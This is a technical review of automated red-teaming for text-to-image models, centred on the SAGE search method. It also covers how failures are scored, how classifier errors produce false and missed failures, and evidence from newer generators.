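# Limits of search-based failure finding in text-to-image models

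## How an automatic search for image-generation failures works

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Generators often leave out an object, attach a colour to the wrong thing, distort a body, or show the same kind of person whenever the prompt names a certain profession. For years testers found such failures mostly by hand, writing prompts they suspected would cause trouble and looking at the results. Search-based failure finding automates both steps. One program varies the generator's input, another scores the resulting image, and the search keeps the changes that lower the score. It is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail.

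In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) presented SAGE, which they describe as the first system to search automatically through both readable prompts and the random noise from which an image begins. The paper ends with four things to improve: the loss that stands in for human judgment, the robustness of the image classifiers that loss relies on, the handling of vanishing gradients, and the search over discrete words. Each corresponds to a part of a single formula, but understanding the formula requires some idea of what happens inside a generator.

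### From a prompt to an image

Most generators of recent years are diffusion models. Their training starts from real images, to which the developers add random noise in growing amounts. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, write the result after $t$ steps as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

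Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise, an array of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step, $T$. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, from noise to image. A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding, and converts the sequence of embeddings into a numerical representation of the whole prompt. The sampler then draws the starting noise, $x_T$, at random. In each denoising step, the denoising network estimates the noise present and the sampler removes part of it. These steps repeat until an image is left. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each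 step, so the starting noise is not their only source of randomness.

The prompt influences every step through a technique by the name of classifier-free guidance. The network makes two estimates, one with the encoded prompt $c(s)$ and one with an empty string, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c(s), t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c(\text{""}), t)$$

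When $w = 0$, this is the estimate for the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the image harder towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt.

Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a latent with one sixteenth of the image's height and width and 64 numbers at each position. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image therefore begins as 64 × 64 × 64, or about 262,000, random numbers.

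### Three inputs to search

Liu and colleagues write image generation as $I = G(p, z)$, where the generator $G$ makes an image $I$ from a prompt $p$ and starting noise $z$. A search can vary the prompt's words, their token embeddings, or the noise.

Only the words are discrete, so a search has to jump from one word to another, such as from "chasing" to "watching", with no steps in between. SAGE adds up to ten words, choosing each from at least 100 candidates from a language model. The resulting tree has some $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, branches, far too many to try.

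Because token embeddings are continuous, a search can shift them by any amount. But hardly any points in the embedding space correspond to real words, so a vector that makes the generator fail may not match anything a user could type.

Starting noise is also continuous, but users normally get a random draw instead of choosing it. A failure in this input matters to them if they might actually get the noise that causes it.

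### The search as one formula

Let $S(I, p)$ be the score that an evaluator gives to image $I$ for prompt $p$, high when the image seems to match. An evaluator is any model that scores or labels a generated image, from a simple classifier to a large vision-language model. The search is then

$$\min_{p,\,z}\; S\big(G(p,z),\,p\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p \in \mathcal{L},\; z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

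where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of natural-language prompts and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of plausible noise arrays. SAGE narrows the problem by starting each prompt with "A photo of a" and an object such as a cat. The score can then be the confidence of several classifiers that the object is in the picture.

To check that the noise was plausible, Liu and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could have come from a bell curve, together with limits on the mean and variance. They counted an array as an outlier if the test's p-value fell below 0.05. This cut-off also rejects about one in twenty arrays of ordinary Gaussian noise, so a small share of the failures should be outliers by chance. To keep prompts close to natural language, Plitsis and colleagues added the log-probability that a language model assigns to the prompt to the search objective, so that gibberish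 loses more from this term than it gains from the rest of the objective.

When the input is continuous, a search can use gradients. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $z$ lists, for each number in $z$, the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. The standard way to compute it is backpropagation, which starts at the score and works back through every operation that produced it, multiplying the local rates of change.

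Projected gradient descent then takes a small step against the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted range, returns to the nearest permitted point. A common version uses only the sign of each entry:

$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_z S)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the return to the permitted range. For noise, SAGE applies this update to a perturbation that it adds to a random draw, with a step size of 0.05 and every number in the perturbation held between −1 and 1. It also multiplies each step by a random factor, which Liu and colleagues found helped the search out of dead ends.

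Each of the four difficulties comes from a specific part of the search problem. The surrogate loss difficulty lies in choosing $S$. If $S$ measures only whether a cat is present, the search will find a picture with the wrong number of cats only by accident. Robustness concerns the errors of $S$ on the images it does score, because the minimum may be at a correct picture that the classifier misclassifies. Vanishing gradients come from $G$, because the gradient from the score back to $z$ passes through every denoising step, and a long product of rates can shrink to almost nothing. The discrete search comes from the constraint $p \in \mathcal{L}$, since a sentence has no gradient. Vanishing gradients are less of a problem for embeddings than for noise, because embeddings enter the computation at every denoising step, so a gradient from the last few steps already reaches them.

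### True, false and missed failures

People may disagree with the evaluator's low score for an image. A true failure is an image that people agree does not show what the prompt describes. A false failure is an image that the evaluator rejects but people judge correct. A missed failure is a true failure that the evaluator accepts.

| | People judge the image correct | People judge the image wrong |
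|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts the image | Agreed success | Missed failure |
| Evaluator marks a failure | False failure | True failure, found |

A classifier that fails to recognise a cat in an unusual drawing style produces a false failure. A classifier can also miss real failures. Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open generator, consistently turned "a cat drawing a flower" into a drawing of a cat and a flower. A classifier that only checks for a cat would mark that image as correct.

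They use "negative" to mean that the classifier did not find the object. A "true negative" is therefore a failure of the generator, and a "false negative" is a failure of the classifier. The second term can mislead, because in a test for failures a false negative would normally be a missed failure, but here it is a wrongly reported one.

False failures are also easier to notice than missed failures. A search returns images from the bottom row of the table, and a person who checks those images will catch the false failures. Nobody checks the images the evaluator accepted unless the testers deliberately sample them, so missed failures can go unnoticed however carefully people review the results.

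The human judgments also depend on a threshold. For SAGE, three people rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as correct. The variance of the three ratings was at most 0.222 for 76.2% of the images, which with whole-number ratings means that all three people agreed or one differed by a single point. The distinction between correct and incorrect images is slightly less clear-cut than the table suggests.

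### One bad image or a bad prompt

Liu and colleagues measure SAGE's results with two rates. The search success rate (SSR) is the share of search runs that find a failure within their budget. The failure generation rate (FGR) is the share of failures among 100 images generated from one prompt or embedding with fresh random noise. Each rate has an automatic version, marked A, and a human version, marked H.

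Almost any prompt will fail sometimes, so finding one bad noise array for a prompt is weak evidence against the prompt, though it can reveal a weak spot in the noise space. For five everyday objects that SAGE had picked out as fragile, including an umbrella and a car, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced an unrelated image in 2.7% of random draws. At that failure rate, generating 100 images from a prompt gives about a 94% chance of at least one failure.

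A search for prompts has to average over noise instead:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{L}}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S\big(G(p, z_i),\,p\big)$$

Plitsis and colleagues average in this way over $K$ generations. They study social bias, which can hardly be measured any other way because only a set of images can show it. One picture of a male engineer is not an error, but it may well be an error if a prompt that doesn't mention gender produces men in nearly every picture.

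SSR depends on the failure rate that testers count as a success. In SAGE, a search over embeddings succeeds if the FGR exceeds 80%, while a search over text needs only more than 10%. Liu and colleagues justify the lower threshold by noting that when a few images lack the main object, many of the others misrepresent the prompt in ways their classifiers cannot detect. But 10% is still lenient. "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" failed in 66% of images and the same prompt with "playing with" instead of "chasing" failed in 29%, yet both would count equally towards SSR. An estimate of 10% from 100 images also has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so chance can decide whether a prompt near the threshold counts. SSR also depends on the search budget, which in SAGE is up to 500 iterations for noise and 250 for embeddings, so comparing the SSRs of two methods is not very informative unless their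 budgets were similar.

### What the tester can reach

The searches a tester can run depend on their access to the generator. With its weights, the numbers set during training, a tester can run the model locally, set the noise and backpropagate through every step, as SAGE's gradient searches require. A tester who can see only the internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes while making an image, cannot follow gradients back to the input, but can still apply a small classifier to those values to score a prompt before the image is finished. Plitsis and colleagues call this "grey-box" access. A tester with access only to outputs sends a prompt and receives an image, without seeing any of the computation in between.

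A product can span more than one level. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announced a family of generators that includes a version with downloadable weights, a fully managed service, and a hosted version that lets users set the number of steps and the guidance strength.

Closed services can also change the input. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes an interface in which a language model automatically revises the user's prompt before the image model receives it. A search through this interface works on $G(R(p), z)$, where $R$ is the rewriting. The service returns the revised text, so a tester can see what the generator was asked to draw. But if the revision varies between calls, an FGR for the original prompt reflects variation in both the rewriting and the noise. Rewriting also occurs outside closed services. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a separate language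 model that expands short requests into detailed prompts.

### How generators have changed since 2023

Liu and colleagues tested diffusion models that denoised images with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Most of this design has since changed. In the newer design described in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, predicts the direction in which the noisy latent should move, and the sampler follows that direction from pure noise to a clean latent.

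Language models have also become the usual text encoders. Black Forest Labs paired FLUX.2's transformer with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, and *Z-Image* (2025) uses a 4-billion-parameter language model. *SeFi-Image* (2026) chose its encoder for its grasp of long prompts, counting and spatial relations. The generators of 2023 did badly in these areas, so a prompt that SAGE found to fail then may work now. But the Qwen team writes that prompts with several entities or spatial constraints still frequently lead current models to omit things.

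Sampling now takes far fewer steps. The Qwen team distilled a 40-step model into a 4-step one by training the fast model to imitate the slow one. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) lists a 50-step base version of Z-Image and an 8-step fast one. In such fast models, a gradient has to pass through fewer steps. However, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the undistilled versions of its small model produce more varied outputs than the 4-step ones. If images vary less with the noise, each prompt may come closer to always failing or never failing, and there may be less to find by searching the noise.

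Gradient methods can't be used on some of the strongest generators because their weights aren't public. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports early AI Arena leaderboard scores of 1423 for OpenAI's closed GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and 1228 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen Image 2.1. Alibaba has also moved towards closed models with Qwen-Image-3.0, which was available at release only through an invitation-only interface, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*.

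Not every current generator starts from an array of noise. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image builds a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, each conditioned on those before it, and a decoder converts the sequence into pixels (凤凰网, *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026). A tester can still search its prompts, but the formula's $z$ would have to represent the random choices among tokens, which are discrete, like words.

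## SAGE: searching for ordinary prompts that fail

Before SAGE, automatic methods for finding failures mostly produced gibberish prompts that few people would type. Testers who wanted readable prompts wrote them by hand and tended to keep testing the most obvious weakness, scenes with several objects. Liu and colleagues released SAGE in June 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They wanted a program to find failing prompts that people can easily understand, including prompts that reveal kinds of failure no tester had thought to look for.

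Liu and colleagues call SAGE "a starting point" and ask for four improvements. Three of them, including "alternative search strategies for discrete search", affect its search for prompts. The fourth, handling vanishing gradients, mainly concerns its search over starting noise.

### Building a prompt word by word

Starting from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", SAGE adds one word at a time, going through the same steps for each:

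1. LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, proposes at least 100 words that could come next. SAGE looks up the token embedding of every candidate.
2. SAGE draws one array of starting noise and keeps it until it has chosen the word.
3. It sets up two vectors, $e_x$ for the next word and $e_y$ for the word after that. Both start at random values within the range found in the candidates' embeddings.
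4. The generator makes an image from the prompt followed by the two vectors, and an ensemble of classifiers estimates how likely it is that the image contains a cat. SAGE shifts both vectors slightly in the direction that lowers this estimate, while a second term pulls $e_x$ towards the nearest candidate. It does this up to 100 times.
5. SAGE replaces $e_x$ with the closest candidate, a step known as nearest-word projection. It adds that word to the prompt and discards $e_y$.

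The search ends when the sentence is complete or SAGE has added ten words. A full-length search therefore takes up to 1,000 gradient iterations, each with a new image.

The formulas printed in the paper conflict in sign. The update rule is correct if the ensemble's output is high when the object is present, which is how the main text describes it. But the appendix defines the output as a sum of terms $1-2P_i$, which is high when the object is absent, and with that definition the search would make the cat easier to recognise. The paper also chooses the next word by an "arg min" over cosine similarity, which would select the candidate least like the optimised vector. Reversing the sign in the appendix and changing "arg min" to "arg max" gives a version that matches the description in words:

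$$J(e_x,e_y)=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big(2P_i(I)-1\big)-\lambda\cos(e_x,e_{c^*})$$

$$(e_x,e_y)\leftarrow\Pi\big((e_x,e_y)-r\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla J)\big)$$

$$w=\arg\max_{c}\,\cos(e_x,e_c)$$

Here $I$ is the generated image, $P_i(I)$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the object, and $q$ is the number of classifiers. The vector $e_{c^*}$ is the candidate embedding nearest to $e_x$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.05, $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\Pi$ keeps every entry between −2.5 and 2.5. The last line gives the word $w$ that SAGE adds.

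The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the term that draws $e_x$ towards real words has little influence. Changing $e_x$ from orthogonal to a candidate to perfectly aligned with it lowers $J$ by 0.1, which is no more than the effect of a 5-percentage-point drop in one classifier's confidence. The optimised vector can therefore end up some distance from any word, and the real word that replaces it may not have the same effect. The published pseudocode adds the word without checking whether the image still fails.

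The second vector, $e_y$, is meant to help SAGE find words that are harmless themselves but make the prompt easier to break with the next word. Liu and colleagues found that optimising two vectors worked better than optimising one. However, nothing in the optimisation moves $e_y$ towards a real word. SAGE also has a separate search that optimises a single embedding without this constraint, and the vectors it finds can make the generator ignore the rest of the prompt. If $e_y$ becomes such a vector, the image fails almost regardless of $e_x$, so the gradient is little help in choosing which word to add.

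SAGE also simplifies its treatment of noise by using only one noise array to choose each word. It draws a new array for the next word but never averages over arrays during the search. It tests a prompt across many arrays only after the prompt is finished, to measure its FGR.

### Results on twenty kinds of object

Liu and colleagues searched for failures with 20 common objects, 12 of them animals and the other 8 vehicles, furniture or electronics. None was a person, so the results reveal little about failures in drawing people. They ran each experiment 512 times, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the older diffusion model GLIDE, and DeepFloyd, a 2023 generator that uses the language model T5-XXL as its text encoder. They compared their method with greedy search, which tries every candidate for the next word and keeps the one with the lowest score.

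| Generator | Search | SSR(A) | SSR(H) | FGR(A) | FGR(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Greedy | 9.6% | 6.4% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Greedy | 2.1% | 3.5% | 27.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 47.5% | 52.1% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 60.9% | 70.7% | 34.2% | 76.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed success in about 306 of SAGE's 512 searches and 33 of the greedy ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A search counted as a success only if people also found the prompt intelligible.

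The low 10% threshold for success doesn't explain SAGE's lead. The FGR columns average over successful searches only, and SAGE's successful prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed in 67.5% of images by human judgment, against 29.5% for the greedy ones. So although the threshold allows it, the 59.8% is unlikely to consist mostly of prompts that usually work.

### Why the greedy comparison is hard to interpret

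SAGE's lead over greedy search may come from its gradients, which greedy search doesn't use. Both start from the same template and take their candidates from the same language model. Their budgets also look similar. Greedy search scores 100 candidates for each word and SAGE runs up to 100 iterations, so if greedy search makes one image per candidate, both generate about 1,000 images for a ten-word prompt. SAGE does more computation per image because it also calculates a gradient.

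But greedy search relies on one classifier, a Vision Transformer (ViT), while SAGE uses the whole ensemble. This difference matters a great deal because greedy search always takes the lowest of 100 scores. Suppose the ViT misclassifies 2% of correct images. Among 100 correct images, the chance of at least one misclassification is about 87%, and a misclassified image is likely to have a very low score. Greedy search would then often choose a word that does nothing to make the generator fail, because the ViT misclassified its image.

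Liu and colleagues found evidence that the evaluator can make this much difference. In a test of 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding one classifier to the ensemble raised the share of true failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. The gap between SAGE and greedy search therefore does not measure the value of gradients alone.

SAGE also looks one word ahead, whereas greedy search judges each word by its immediate effect. A word such as "fighting" may not remove the cat from the picture until another noun follows, so greedy search would have no reason to choose it.

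Running greedy search with the full ensemble, and SAGE with the ViT alone, would separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the search method. It would also be useful to test sentences that LLaMA completes without any search, since a long sentence about a cat may well fail in more than 10% of images anyway. The low success of greedy search suggests that this isn't common, but greedy search also selects its words, so its prompts aren't a fair sample of ordinary sentences.

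### Changing the language model or the template

The language model supplies every word SAGE can choose, and changing the model mainly affected whether the prompts made sense. Liu and colleagues ran 256 searches each with LLaMA, GPT-2 and T5. When the human evaluators ignored whether a prompt made sense, the success rates were 58.6%, 60.5% and 57.4%, differences well within chance. When they also required an intelligible prompt, the rate fell only to 56.3% for LLaMA, but to 48.0% for GPT-2 and 49.2% for T5. About one in five of GPT-2's otherwise successful prompts was unintelligible, compared with about one in 25 of LLaMA's.

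The language model thus seems to affect readability more than the ability to cause failures. Even on readability, LLaMA's final lead of 8 points over GPT-2 is slightly less than two standard errors, and Liu and colleagues describe its performance as only slightly better. Asking for more candidates per word gives the search more ways to succeed, but they warn that it also produces more invalid prompts.

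A prompt can be intelligible but uncommon. One of the examples describes a cat performing a traditional dance of the Khasi people, which few users are likely to request. The human evaluation establishes that the prompts are readable, but it doesn't measure how often users would encounter the failures.

SAGE's fixed opening, "A photo of a", probably makes its measured failure rates lower than they would be for prompts in general. Liu and colleagues chose it because it often gives the best images, so that a failure would be harder to blame on poor wording. When they let SAGE write prompts from scratch, SSR(H) rose from 59.8% to 75.2% and FGR(H) from 67.5% to 77.1%. Removing the opening words from prompts they had already found also raised the human failure rate, from 52% to 65% for the Khasi dance and from 97% to 99% for "a cat fighting fish".

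### A cat fighting fish

Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually produces good images for "A photo of a cat and fish". When "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the images contain no cat. SAGE's classifiers gave a rate of 96%, so the automatic score and human judgment agree in this case.

Liu and colleagues found that the generator consistently interprets the phrase as a type of fish. That reading is possible, since "fighting fish" is a name for bettas, small fish popular in aquariums, and English grammar allows "a cat-fighting fish", a fish that fights cats. But hardly anyone would intend it, and most people would picture a cat, because they read "a photo of a cat" and take the cat as the subject before they reach the verb.

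Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make this mistake. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the error isn't inherent in CLIP and appears to be specific to how Stable Diffusion 2.1 handles this phrase. The prompt "a cat fighting a fish", which has only one sensible reading, would be a simple test of whether the generator has trouble with fights or just with the name.

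The name can't explain every failure with verbs. The cat was missing from 96% of the images generated from "A photo of a cat tracking bears", although no animal is called a tracking bear. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Some actions rarely appear in real life, such as a cat teaching a horse to walk, so the text encoder and the denoising network have had little chance to learn them. Other actions require an animal to change shape. When the prompt described a cat chasing a dog, the generator often drew an unidentifiable object behind the dog.

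Another search from June 2023, *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), ran into a similar problem with word meanings. It used gradients to choose words that make the main object disappear. "A photo of a bat" gave the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" gave a baseball bat. A heat map of the parts of the image most strongly associated with "bat" marked the stick-shaped object, so the generator had used the word, but in its other sense. The same test on the fish images would help show whether the generator ignored "cat" or made it part of the fish.

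However, most English speakers would also expect a baseball bat from "a bat and a ball". The image counts as a failure only because the search started from the animal and kept that label after adding the ball. Adding the fish leaves the cat as the natural subject, so the missing cat is a true failure. A search that changes a prompt needs to check that the new prompt still refers to the original object, and a classifier that detects that object in the image can't check this.

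### Ten types of failure

Liu and colleagues manually sorted the prompts they found into ten types, according to what they thought had caused the failures. The table gives an example or description of each type, along with its average human FGR on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Type | What goes wrong | FGR(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | The cat is missing from "a cat fighting fish" | 66.3% |
| Noun and verb | "A cat drawing a flower" becomes a drawing of both | 90.4% |
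| Noun and adjective | An adjective attaches to the wrong object | 91.5% |
| Subject and object | Two things merge, as in a wine bottle with a cat's head | 78.9% |
| Striking words | One distinctive word dominates the image | 73.3% |
| Several objects | "Several people and a panda" gives only pandas | 80.7% |
| Numbers | The number of objects is wrong | 95.5% |
| Parts | "Cat feet" gives fluffy human feet | 87.3% |
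| Viewpoints | "Looking from below" still gives a front view | 89.5% |
| Fractions | The image does not show half of an object | 71.8% |

These percentages describe prompts that the search selected because they fail, so the 95.5% figure is not Stable Diffusion 2.1's failure rate on all requests involving a number. The percentages also do not show which type is most common. The list does show that failures extend well beyond scenes with several objects, which received most of the attention in earlier work.

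To look for causes, Liu and colleagues replaced key words with synonyms, swapped subjects and objects, reworded prompts while keeping the idea, and compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd's failure rate was only 26.5% for noun-verb relations and 31.4% for noun-adjective relations. It improved much less on specific actions, where it still failed in 50.1% of images. In 33.2% of its images for these prompts, all the main objects were present but looked strange or distorted.

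They conclude that some failures come from the text encoder, which encodes the sentence incorrectly, and others from the diffusion model, which can't draw what was encoded correctly. This fits the results, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two generators also differ in their denoising networks and training, which could explain some of DeepFloyd's improvement.

DeepFloyd's improvement looks smaller when SAGE searches for new failures on it directly. The search succeeded in 52.1% of runs, compared with 59.8% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the prompts it found for DeepFloyd failed in 60.4% of images. DeepFloyd's better language model removed many of the known errors, but SAGE still found plenty of new ones.

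Explanations of the merged objects also differ. Liu and colleagues blame CLIP's training. They say many of the training captions describe a single object, so the encoder may combine the features of several things into one. Du and colleagues looked at the denoising process. For "a silver salmon and a feather", the generator drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. They reproduced this by starting with a prompt for the salmon alone and switching to one for a feather early in denoising, once the outline had begun to form. When they switched from the salmon to "a magician" in the same way, the image looked nothing like a magician.

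Their explanation is that objects with similar outlines can merge because the outline forms first and either object can fill it. Both causes may contribute. DeepFloyd's lower failure rate for subjects and objects, 42.6% compared with 78.9%, is consistent with the text encoder playing a role. But no prompt in the salmon experiment contains both nouns, so an encoder that confuses them can't be the whole explanation.

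### Evidence from newer generators

No one appears to have published a rerun of SAGE on generators from 2025 or 2026, so its success rates apply to models that are several generations old. Evidence about newer models has to come from tests with fixed prompts.

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, wrote 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each of 27 types of failure and had people judge the images. Flux, a predecessor of FLUX.2, attached colours to the right objects in 93.3% of cases. It succeeded on 52% of prompts about action and motion and on 33.3% of those about perspective. None of the five generators tested got any of the counting prompts right.

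DeepFloyd's results had already suggested a similar pattern. Newer generators link adjectives to nouns much better, but actions and viewpoints remain difficult. The individual figures are rough, because a rate of 52% on about 25 prompts has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The zero for counting also reflects how hard the prompts were. Hayes and colleagues note that they can adjust the difficulty almost mechanically by asking for more objects or longer text.

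Other results suggest more progress with actions. *FAIL* (2026) lists scores on UniGen-Bench, a fixed benchmark. The action score rose from 49.1 for Hunyuan-DiT, a 2024 model, to 84.1 for Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, and the relationship score rose from 59.6 to 79.7.

A higher average score on fixed prompts doesn't show how many failures a search would find, because a search looks for the worst prompts rather than typical ones. For example, DeepFloyd handled several of the known types of failure far better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, but SAGE still found failing prompts in about half the runs on it. Later work on automatic search has not filled the gap either. *FailureAtlas* (2025) uses a different search method, but tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, both from 2023 or earlier.

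## SAGE's classifiers: false failures and missed failures

SAGE's search follows the gradient towards images in which its classifiers don't detect the cat. The classifiers' score doesn't distinguish images that really lack the cat from images in which the classifiers miss it, so the search tends to end with whichever kind is easier to reach.

Liu and colleagues report that it was usually easier to fool the classifier than to make the image model fail. Most images with a high surrogate loss showed the object clearly. Much of SAGE's design is therefore meant to make the classifiers harder to fool.

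### Small changes that mislead a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how little it takes to change a classifier's answer. They started with a correctly classified image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

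Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the valid range. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the average change across 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. In another test, a car classifier stopped recognising cars in photographs where anyone could still see them. If a generator produced such an image, SAGE would wrongly report that the car was missing.

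Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the large number of inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by

$$w^\top\eta=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $\eta$ is the change to the image, $n$ is now the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With $\epsilon=0.007$ and an average weight of 0.01, the total shifts by more than 10, although no single pixel looks different. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their quick way of producing adversarial examples moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the gradient, and SAGE's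 update uses the same sign rule. SAGE is thus an adaptation of a technique that researchers developed to fool classifiers.

SAGE can change only the noise, an embedding or a word, which the generator then turns into a picture. Because SAGE can't edit pixels directly, it has some protection against images that mislead the classifier, but it can still produce many of them. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) describes a method that optimises token embeddings in Stable Diffusion to produce natural-looking images that a classifier gets wrong. SAGE optimises the same kind of vector, so it can find such images unintentionally.

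### Texture and unfamiliar styles

A classifier may also reject a correct picture because its style is unusual. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an entire image. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave this picture a 63.9% probability of showing an Indian elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

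They suggested the training data as a likely cause. A network can classify most photographs in ImageNet, the standard training collection, from small patches of surface, so it has little need to learn whole shapes. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture filled more of the picture, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. In their own experiment, they removed one type of information at a time from ordinary photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained.

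| | Texture smoothed away | Picture cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| CLIP's image network | 94.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling, which breaks up small shapes such as ears and wheels, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape.

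Liu and colleagues attributed SAGE's false failures to a bias towards texture and to drastic changes of style. Burgert and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first explanation, especially since SAGE's classifiers are mostly ViTs, which coped well with smoothing. The second explanation is better supported. Smoothing a photograph leaves its outlines and colours largely intact, so it is a much milder change than turning it into a drawing. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, report that one ViT classified 79.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 29.2% of sketches and 16.6% of pictures repainted in another style. A generator that responds to a prompt with an ink drawing of a cat could therefore get a low score whether or not the classifiers are biased towards texture.

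### Four evaluators in one score

SAGE's ensemble contains a standard ViT, an object detector from the Detectron2 library, DAT, which Mao and colleagues trained to withstand altered images, and a classifier that uses only outlines. The ViT assigns the whole picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and SAGE counts every type of cat, such as "tabby" or "tiger cat", as a cat. The object detector examines separate regions, so it can find a small cat in a scene that a classifier might label as a kitchen.

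Discrete adversarial training (DAT) trains a classifier on altered images. An image-compression network first replaces each patch of a training image with the closest entry from a fixed set of visual building blocks. The training program then alters the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error and passes it through the network again, which changes some of the blocks. The classifier trains on the resulting images, which stay much closer to real photographs than ordinary adversarial examples do.

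The largest DAT model set a record on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. Mao and colleagues also raised its accuracy on repainted pictures from 26.4% to 32.8%, so it still misclassified about two in three. SAGE's task is easier, because it doesn't matter which type of cat the model picks, but unusual styles clearly still cause errors.

A good result on damaged photographs is also weak evidence that a model will withstand a search. Most of Mao and colleagues' adversarial tests used a single-step attack, which cut the largest model's accuracy from 87.0% to 63.8%, whereas SAGE takes up to 500 steps when it searches the noise. DAT also helped against several stronger attacks, but another training method, AdvProp, did better against the single-step attack. On a smaller ViT, AdvProp kept 72.4% accuracy and DAT 51.8%. Liu and colleagues chose DAT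 for its record on ImageNet-C, which measures a different kind of robustness.

Liu and colleagues found that the ensemble of these three models still produced many false failures, so they added a ViT trained on Canny edge maps, which are line drawings made by an algorithm that marks where brightness changes sharply. An edge map has no colour and little surface detail, so a cat in elephant skin can look similar to an ordinary cat.

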